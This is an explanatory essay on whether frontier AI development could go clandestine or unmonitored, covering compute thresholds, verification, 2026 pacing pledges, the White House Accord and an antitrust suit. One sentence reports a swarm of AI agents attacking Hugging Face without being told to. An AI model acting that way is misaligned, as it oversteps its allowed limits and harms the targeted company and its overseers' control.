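# Could AI development move out of sight, and what would that do to cooperation between leading firms?

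## What clandestine and unmonitored AI development mean

Frontier AI development is research and training aimed at AI systems at least as capable as the best existing ones. A few companies dominate it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They do much of it publicly, announcing models, selling access to them and publishing some test results. In 2026 these firms began to discuss slowing the work down together, and they made safety commitments that carry no legal penalty if broken. A common objection is that such restraint would shift the work to places where nobody can see it. Assessing that objection requires knowing who else could continue the work if these firms held back, and who would be able to detect it.

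Several kinds of organisation could continue developing AI out of sight, at very different levels. Chinese companies are the obvious candidates. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that their best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. New laboratories also have money. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups, all founded within two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. A government could run its own programme. A leading firm could also keep developing models internally without releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased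 AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies already have models the public cannot use.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes who might notice a forbidden project. Foreign governments have satellites and can monitor electricity use. Customs officers see chip shipments, banks see the payments, and employees, contractors or local residents may report something odd. Most of these observers would notice a building or a purchase. Finding out what the machines inside were computing is harder and often takes an insider.

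### What frontier development needs

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. When somebody types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

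A training run sets a model's weights, which start out as more or less random values. The training program takes a stretch of text, computes a prediction of what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages use other signals. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

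All this arithmetic takes computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or in operations. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"), and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the training runs of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training.

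Take 10,000 H100s and run them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a few times the 2024 figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a cluster of this size with about 10 megawatts of electric power, roughly the average draw of eight thousand American homes. A thousand chips could reach the same total in a thousand days and would attract far less attention, but the model would arrive almost three years after the start, when the frontier had moved on. Frontier development had already outgrown 10,000 chips by early 2025 and was approaching hundreds of thousands, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research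 organisation RAND.

Besides chips and the power to run them, a developer needs data, skilled people, and methods, which include algorithms and the many small tricks that make a large run succeed. These spread more easily than chips do. A data set is a file that can be copied, a researcher can change employers and take along most of what he or she knows, and a method is available to everybody once it is published or leaked. In the LessWrong discussion *additional research for plan a*, which concerns a scenario that limits progress in algorithms while compute keeps growing, one participant writes, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." Chips are physical objects that somebody has to ship, and very few factories in the world can make the advanced ones.

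For this reason, most research on hidden AI projects is about chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, whereas a concealed building may be hard to find and a developer can spread one training run over several buildings. Many proposed rules likewise apply only above a certain amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a rule-maker can set this threshold as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). The choice matters because the thousand slow chips above would stay under a limit on speed but still reach a limit on the total.

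### Hidden work and unexamined work

Clandestine development is AI development whose existence someone deliberately hides from those who would object to it or regulate it. Unmonitored development is AI development that no outside body examines, whether or not anyone is hiding it.

AI development is clandestine when a developer deliberately hides a project's existence from people who would object to it or regulate it. Keeping only the methods secret does not count, because nearly every company does that, and a definition that covered all trade secrets would be useless. A project that nobody happens to have heard of does not count either, because no one is hiding it. Concealing an upcoming model from a competitor's marketing department is also excluded, as ordinary business practice.

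An outside body is one that the developer does not control, such as a regulator, an auditor with real access, inspectors from another country or a committee of the legislature. To "examine" development, that body has to look at the work itself. Reading the developer's announcements does not count, and testing the product on sale is a weak form of examination. Baker and colleagues list what such product tests would miss, including every large system that a developer uses without offering it to the public. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester and make the product behave better during the test.

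The tests give different answers often enough that all four combinations occur.

| | An outside body examines the work | No outside body examines it |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody hides it** | A secret state programme that reports to a closed committee of the legislature | A training run that a firm conceals from its auditor |
| **Nobody hides it** | A model that independent evaluators study before release | An announced laboratory that lets no outsider in |

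Governments have long experience with the top left cell, although the combination looks odd. In the United States, covert action abroad requires written authorisation from the president and notice to the congressional intelligence committees, as Pasquale and Johnson (2019) explain in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*. A few legislators therefore know about the action, while the target country and the American public do not. A secret AI programme under similar rules would be clandestine towards the world and monitored at home, but the monitoring would do little to reassure a foreign rival.

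American intelligence officers use "clandestine" and "covert" more strictly than people who write about AI. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) collects the official definitions. A clandestine operation conceals the act itself, and the Department of Defense describes it as one conducted "in such a way as to assure secrecy or concealment". A covert operation is planned to conceal the sponsor, or at least to let the sponsor deny involvement, though its effects may be obvious. Writers on AI tend to use "covert project" for any organised secret effort by a state, a firm or a group. "Hidden project" is the plainer term, and the activities of such a project are clandestine in the intelligence sense.

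If a government secretly funds an apparently private company that trains its models openly, the development is not clandestine under the stricter usage, because everyone can see it. That is awkward, since the people who would object to the government's involvement don't know about it.

### Four settings

The objection that restraint drives AI development out of sight covers at least four situations, and in each the developer hides from different people.

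In a **secret breach**, a company that has promised to hold back breaks its promise and hides the work from the other signatories, any auditor, and probably most of its own staff, since any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways compute can go undeclared. The firm may own a data centre that nobody knows about, or it may use a well-known one for something it has not reported. Misusing a known data centre requires no construction or unusual purchases, so a satellite photograph taken during the breach would look like one taken the week before. Verification, in which outsiders check that a party is doing what it promised, therefore has to cover how the machines are used as well as where they are.

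**A firm outside the agreement.** A company that never joined the agreement has nothing to hide from those that did. It may keep its methods from competitors, and if it is breaking a law it will want to hide that from the authorities, but it can announce its models openly. Chinese developers mostly let anyone download their best models, as 80,000 Hours describes. A slowdown among American firms could shift work to such companies without any secrecy. This case therefore fits only the broad form of the objection, that work will escape the agreement. Whether the work also escapes examination depends on the law in the company's own country.

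In a **secret state programme**, a government hides its work from rival governments, usually from its own public, and sometimes from most of its own officials. It may run the laboratory itself or enlist a company. Scher and Thiergart mainly have this kind of adversary in mind. They ask, in effect, how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to a bilateral deal, and they assume that any cheating would come from well-resourced states. That assumption suits treaties but not promises among companies, which a state programme cannot breach because it is not party to them. However, the programme's existence, or even the suspicion of it, may still change what the companies are willing to promise.

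**Small or scattered groups** may be criminals, hobbyists, university laboratories or minor companies. Some hide from the police or a regulator, but many aren't hiding and go unnoticed because they are small. Most proposals for checking AI development deliberately leave them out. Baker and colleagues cover only "large-scale" work, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. They argue that a lower threshold would mean intruding on weaker clusters and even on consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if nobody runs it at scale.

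A single developer with chips at many sites is different from many independent groups, though the two are easy to confuse. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and they expect this arrangement to attract anyone evading a ban. But a single firm or government would control all those sites, and Baker and colleagues treat chips in many places as one cluster if one entity controls them. In the terms used here, a company that spreads a forbidden run over ten buildings is committing a secret breach, and a government that does so is running a secret programme. Fifty unconnected groups with a hundred chips each are a separate case, and their combined chip count is a poor guide to what any of them could train.

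### Five hard examples

Definitions like these look tidy until somebody applies them, so it is worth trying them on cases near the border.

A laboratory can disclose no results for years without being clandestine if its existence, purpose and investors are public. Of the 29 new laboratories in the count that Singh cites, fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code. The best known is Safe Superintelligence Inc, founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, and it says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The work of such a laboratory is unmonitored if no outside body examines it. The work would become clandestine if the laboratory had to report large training runs to a regulator and concealed one.

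A classified government project whose existence is public may still have clandestine parts. Suppose a defence ministry announces an AI programme, with a budget and a director, and classifies everything else. The programme as a whole is not clandestine, but a second data centre that the ministry denies having would be, as would a hidden training run far beyond the announced purpose. The tests therefore apply to pieces of work, not to organisations, and the same is true for a respectable company with one undeclared run in a declared building. A legislative committee or an audit office may well monitor the classified programme, but other countries cannot. For them, it differs from a hidden project mainly because they know which government to ask about it.

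A model that only its developer uses is probably the most common of the five cases. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises the report by Mills. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer can hold a model back without concealing it from anyone entitled to know about it, but outsiders may still not have examined it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not deployed safeguards on internal use. If no outsider has access to the model, it is unmonitored. If the firm had also promised to disclose models of that strength and kept quiet about this one, it would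 be committing a secret breach, even though the machines and code would be the same.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and alters it on private machines does not need to hide, but the work is unmonitored because usually nobody examines it. It becomes clandestine if the person conceals it from people who would stop it, as a criminal group might. Such work may not count as frontier development. Further training of a downloaded model normally costs far less than making the model did, and if the best downloadable models trail the leading ones by about six months, anyone making a modest alteration starts from behind. The altered model can still be dangerous, but it does not show that frontier development itself has moved to private machines.

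The last case is a data centre that runs on smuggled chips. Somebody has hidden how the chips got there, but the AI development itself may be entirely open. A company could train a model on illegally imported hardware, publish the weights and discuss the work publicly. Only the supply of chips would then be clandestine. If the operator also conceals the building and the training run, because either would reveal the chips, the development is clandestine too, even if it breaks only a trade law.

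Chips with no known owner have not necessarily been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably conclude that this leaves room for hidden facilities, but an unidentified owner may also be a mid-sized cloud company that has never published its inventory.

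## What the leading firms have agreed and whom it leaves out

During 2026 the leading firms, or the people who run them, signed several texts about the pace and safety of frontier development. The signatories mainly agreed to let outsiders examine their work and made almost no commitment to do less of it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have rival developers stop certain activities if a model failed a set of evaluations, and resume them only after reaching certain safety thresholds. It has four versions, which differ in what makes developers stop. In the loosest, only public pressure makes them pause. In the second, developers agree beforehand on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any one model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests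 and the pause. The main commitments of 2026 borrow the outside auditor from this proposal, but not the rule that all developers pause when one firm's model fails.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) shows 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. The total later passed 1,300.

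The letter is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving this, and that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of this research.

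The open letter asks for a way to slow automated AI research, but nobody who signed it promised to slow down. It calls for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" and that the companies want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's statement, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

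The signatories turned to the government because they believed no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A later report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) turns their request into recommendations for governments: Washington should use its talks on AI with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes should work together to develop the technical means of verification. The recommendations put no duty on the companies whose staff wrote the letter.

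### Amodei's three steps and the evaluator pledges

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. By "pacing" he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety research.

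His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

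Admitting outside evaluators was the only proposal that came with a commitment. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did, and Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. The leading firms already supported outside testing by then. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar recommendations by mid-July, and Clark remarked that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party tests.

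Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" what a company is really doing. Evaluators who work in the building and can read internal documents also have a fair chance of coming across systems that the company uses but does not sell, which product tests miss.

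Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, first responded to the proposal with "Dario is right." He then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If firms did that, the most advanced AI would keep improving while the public saw less of it, without any firm having to hide anything. Without evaluators inside the firms, the result would be more of the unmonitored internal development described earlier.

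Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also sets out five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI without people), and a general power to pace the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

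In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi favours a slowdown but does not find this reassuring. He considers the safety practices that Anthropic holds up as a model "woefully inadequate", and objects that a company that races to the front to set a good example also draws its competitors into racing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. (Musk had renamed xAI SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED, and both names remain in use.)

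The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The longest extracts from the accord, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also include a promise to meet and set standards, and a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

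None of the four layers addresses the speed of development, so a company could double the size of its next training run and still fully comply, as long as its controls worked. The layers don't address chips either, although Nvidia, a major chip seller, is a signatory.

The external audit is the part of the Accord most relevant to hidden work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two firms could both pass audits that have little in common. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the company has declared all its work. Amodei describes the Accord as having advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The two are similar, but periodic visits by an auditor would seem to satisfy the Accord's wording too.

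The president called the arrangement corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy. The group is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

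### What outsiders could detect under each arrangement

The table compares the four arrangements. Its last column refers to the four settings described earlier: secret breaches, firms outside the agreement, secret state programmes, and small or scattered groups.

| Arrangement | Who signed | What it covers | Who checks | What happens on breach | Settings it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | More than 1,300 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | A request for tools to pace automated AI research | Nobody | There is no promise to break | None |
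| Amodei's proposals for coordination (September) | Amodei alone; Altman and Musk support pacing in general | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators, where firms admit them | No agreed terms | None so far |
| Evaluator pledges (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety practices, incidents, training processes and finished models | Embedded outside evaluators | No legal penalty; evaluators report incidents | Secret breach, inside these two firms |
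| White House Accord (29 September) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and President Trump | Controls on models in training and deployment | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | No legal penalty; the board committee sees that problems are fixed | Secret breach, if it shows up in the audited controls |

Only one of the four settings appears in the last column, and even that one is covered unevenly. Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice when a company uses a known data centre for something it has not reported, because they are around the people and records involved every day. They would have more trouble detecting a data centre the company had never declared, since someone would have to accidentally reveal it or the payments would have to appear in the accounts. Evaluators at one company, such as Anthropic, also learn nothing about another,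 such as Google.

The firms have also promised little that they could secretly breach. If a signatory of the Accord secretly trained a much larger model, it would break its word only if the run escaped the controls it had agreed to maintain, because there is no agreed ceiling yet. The evaluators are therefore more useful for preparing a pacing agreement than for enforcing one. This is roughly how Amodei presents them, and he calls this step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable.

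The arrangements provide no information about the other three settings, which are a Chinese company, a defence ministry and fifty unconnected groups with rented chips. None of them has let in evaluators or signed any of the agreements. Binding laws could cover some of them.

### Pausing alone

Before any of these texts appeared, Anthropic had made its willingness to pause alone conditional. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

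Under the old rule, Anthropic had to consider only whether its safeguards were good enough, but now it also has to consider how far behind the next developer is. Suppose a model needs safeguards that will take three months to finish. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, Anthropic can wait and still be ahead. If the competitor is a month behind, waiting would put Anthropic in second place, and the policy allows it to carry on. The promise to pause is weakest in a close race, when developers also have the most reason to skimp on safety.

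There is a decent argument for the change. If one company stops while several equally advanced companies continue, it does not slow the frontier much, and it loses its influence over how the others behave. The employees made a similar point in July when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But the condition makes a safety decision depend on an estimate of competitors' progress, which is less reliable when a competitor hides its work.

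If all the leading firms agree to slow down by the same amount, each should keep its position. Amodei makes this case when he writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) gives the filing date as 18 September. The case is a proposed class action, meaning the four want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the leading rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and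 that subscribers will get less for their money.

The plaintiffs object to the agreement among competitors, which they call an illegal "shortcut", but not to slowing down itself. They accept that a company may decide on its own to go slower for the sake of safety, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control a technology that could kill everyone.

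As evidence of an agreement, the plaintiffs point mostly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They trace its beginnings to the July letter. On the public record, this looks like a weak agreement, if it is one at all. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan, and Musk's three words do not specify what anyone would do. A pact to slow down would normally include some idea of who slows and by how much. Private messages between the firms could change this picture if the plaintiffs obtain any.

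The executives had anticipated the legal problem and disagreed about it. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate or at least permit such talks, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the companies could begin without an exemption. Both could be right, depending on the measure. Each company can admit evaluators separately, and the plaintiffs' own reasoning would allow that. A shared limit on the rate of progress is much closer to what the plaintiffs say is forbidden, and Amodei himself concedes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

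The court has not yet decided whether there was an illegal agreement, and the disputes reported so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and move it to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then refused to let the company separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). Until the court rules on the alleged agreement, any firm that discusses the pace of AI development with a competitor takes a legal risk.

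In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies endanger public health and so violate the state's law on unfair competition, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The leading firms also face a separate lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would bind only the five companies they sued.

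### The firms and countries outside

Smaller developers worry instead that a slowdown would fix the present ranking in place. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates and develops open-source AI tools. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an industry-wide freeze, he says in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, expects that shut-out rivals would have to sell to an incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the laboratories with the most compute,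 capital and distribution.

The complaint about a freeze also applies to a common speed limit, which would preserve a six-month gap if it applied to everybody. None of the leading firms has proposed a freeze. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and Wildeford says the same of the letter's signatories. But Amodei's assurance that firms could slow down without losing commercial advantage is unlikely to comfort a company that has no such advantage. Perplexity, another smaller AI company, told NPR that people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position.

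However, the effect depends on who slows down. Suppose the leaders halve their pace and Bellamy's institute keeps its current one. The institute would gain half a month on them every month and close the gap in a year, or longer if it learns much from what the leaders publish. A slowdown by the leading firms alone should help smaller ones catch up. It entrenches the leaders only if the followers also have to slow down, for example because of a law or because investors lose interest.

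Two common objections to restraint are that it leaves out too many developers and that it protects incumbents, but the same arrangement cannot suffer badly from both faults. If it binds every developer, little work escapes it, but the leaders stay ahead. An arrangement that binds only the leaders reduces their advantage and lets others continue the work outside it. The voluntary texts of 2026 are all of this narrower kind, so critics can fairly object that they leave out too many developers, or that broadening them would protect incumbents.

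Chinese developers are the most important group left out, partly by design. Amodei reserves his second step for companies in democratic countries. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Trump, by contrast, claims that China is the only one happy about talk of a slowdown. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, proposes negotiating a freeze with Beijing on training and releasing new models until both governments can be sure of keeping control. Amodei would accept a deal that includes China only if it had "ironclad verifiability" or terms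 so limited that cheating would not threaten anyone's military survival.

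## The argument that restraint drives AI development out of sight

Critics of a slowdown often argue that if the leading firms hold back, somebody less careful or less visible will do the work instead. The full argument has five premises:

1. Restraint by the leading firms leaves some demand for stronger AI unmet.
2. Others want to meet that demand.
3. They can get the means to do so, above all chips.
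4. They can avoid notice while they work.
5. What they build would be at least as dangerous as what the leading firms gave up.

If all five hold, restraint by visible firms either fails because others soon build the same systems, or backfires because the world ends up in more danger than before.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a government moratorium on models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. She predicted that it would push research "underground, and to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements". She expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that paused, the least cautious researchers to leave for foreign laboratories, and other governments to invest heavily in the hope of getting ahead.

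American officials use a shorter version of this argument, which leaves out premise 4. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Neither man was talking about secret work, and their argument would hold just as well if every Chinese laboratory published everything it did.

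PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts part of this argument. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that banned development "might go underground" and that a rogue state might build advanced AI in secret. The group proposes an international treaty with strong enforcement in response.

Belrose and PauseAI both have a legal ban in mind. The commitments of 2026 are voluntary, so developers who haven't made them can carry on in the open. Under a ban, developers it covered who were determined to continue would have to hide their work or move abroad.

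### What "driven underground" can mean

The phrase covers three mechanisms. Rivals may speed up openly, people and capital may move to new places, or the same developers may hide work they used to do in public. Detecting each one requires different evidence.

If rivals were speeding up openly, their budgets, chip orders and model releases would rise above the path they were on before the slowdown. The comparison with that path is essential because a Chinese company that releases its next model on the date it had already planned is not responding to the slowdown. A newspaper could still easily present the release as proof that restraint had failed.

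Movement of people and capital would show up in employment records, company registrations and investment figures. Belrose points out that researchers can join a foreign laboratory without leaving home, so counting emigrants would miss many of them. Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024, so it cannot be a product of a slowdown that the leading firms began to discuss in 2026. Researchers also leave large companies for many reasons besides wanting to go faster.

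Concealment is the hardest of the three to establish. The evidence would be an employee's testimony, an unreported training run discovered by an evaluator, or chips and electricity that a developer could not account for. The chance of discovery depends on the size of the project and on who is looking. If nobody finds anything, there may be no hidden development, or it may be well hidden. Someone who believes in large-scale hidden development can therefore always explain the lack of evidence, which is a reason to be careful with the claim.

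The distinction also affects which remedies could work, because inspectors cannot stop a rival who is openly racing ahead, and trade negotiators can do little about a firm that lies to its own auditor.

### How much demand a slowdown would leave unmet

Many customers do not need the strongest model available. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares what developers charge for the text their models generate. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, priced its V4 Pro model at $3.96 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. OpenAI has also introduced smaller, cheaper models for routine coding. A company that sorts a million customer emails a month cares a great deal about a fivefold difference in price, and it would lose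 nothing if the strongest models improved more slowly.

Some customers do need greater capability for difficult scientific, software or security problems, but a slowdown would not immediately send them to a competitor. In the earlier example, the leading firms halve their pace and a developer six months behind keeps its own, so the follower needs a year to catch up. Until then, customers would wait longer for improvements, but the strongest model on sale would still come from a firm that had slowed down.

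How much demand goes unmet also depends on what the firms do with the resources they free up. IFP proposes pacing only automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and only once it passes a set threshold. The firms would then shift chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or doing safety research. IFP expects that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. It also wants to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, and if it succeeds, rivals would gain little by ignoring the policy.

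The premise holds for a long freeze but is rather weak for the modest pacing that the leading firms have discussed. It is strongest for buyers who want to be ahead of somebody else, such as a defence ministry or an investor looking for the next dominant company, because a good model will not satisfy them if a rival could have a better one.

### Who would want to fill the gap

Commercial rivals have a motive. The new laboratories described earlier have plenty of money, and Chinese developers already compete closely with American ones. The Global Times article cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The gap looks larger in the dozens of tests from which 80,000 Hours reported a difference of six and a half months. On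 either measure, a Chinese company could reasonably hope to overtake an American firm that stood still.

If American firms leave demand unmet, the rivals most able to meet it will not be allowed to serve all of those customers. In October 2026 the American government barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and ordered them to remove those products from their systems. Private companies can still buy Chinese models, and Microsoft offers one through its cloud service.

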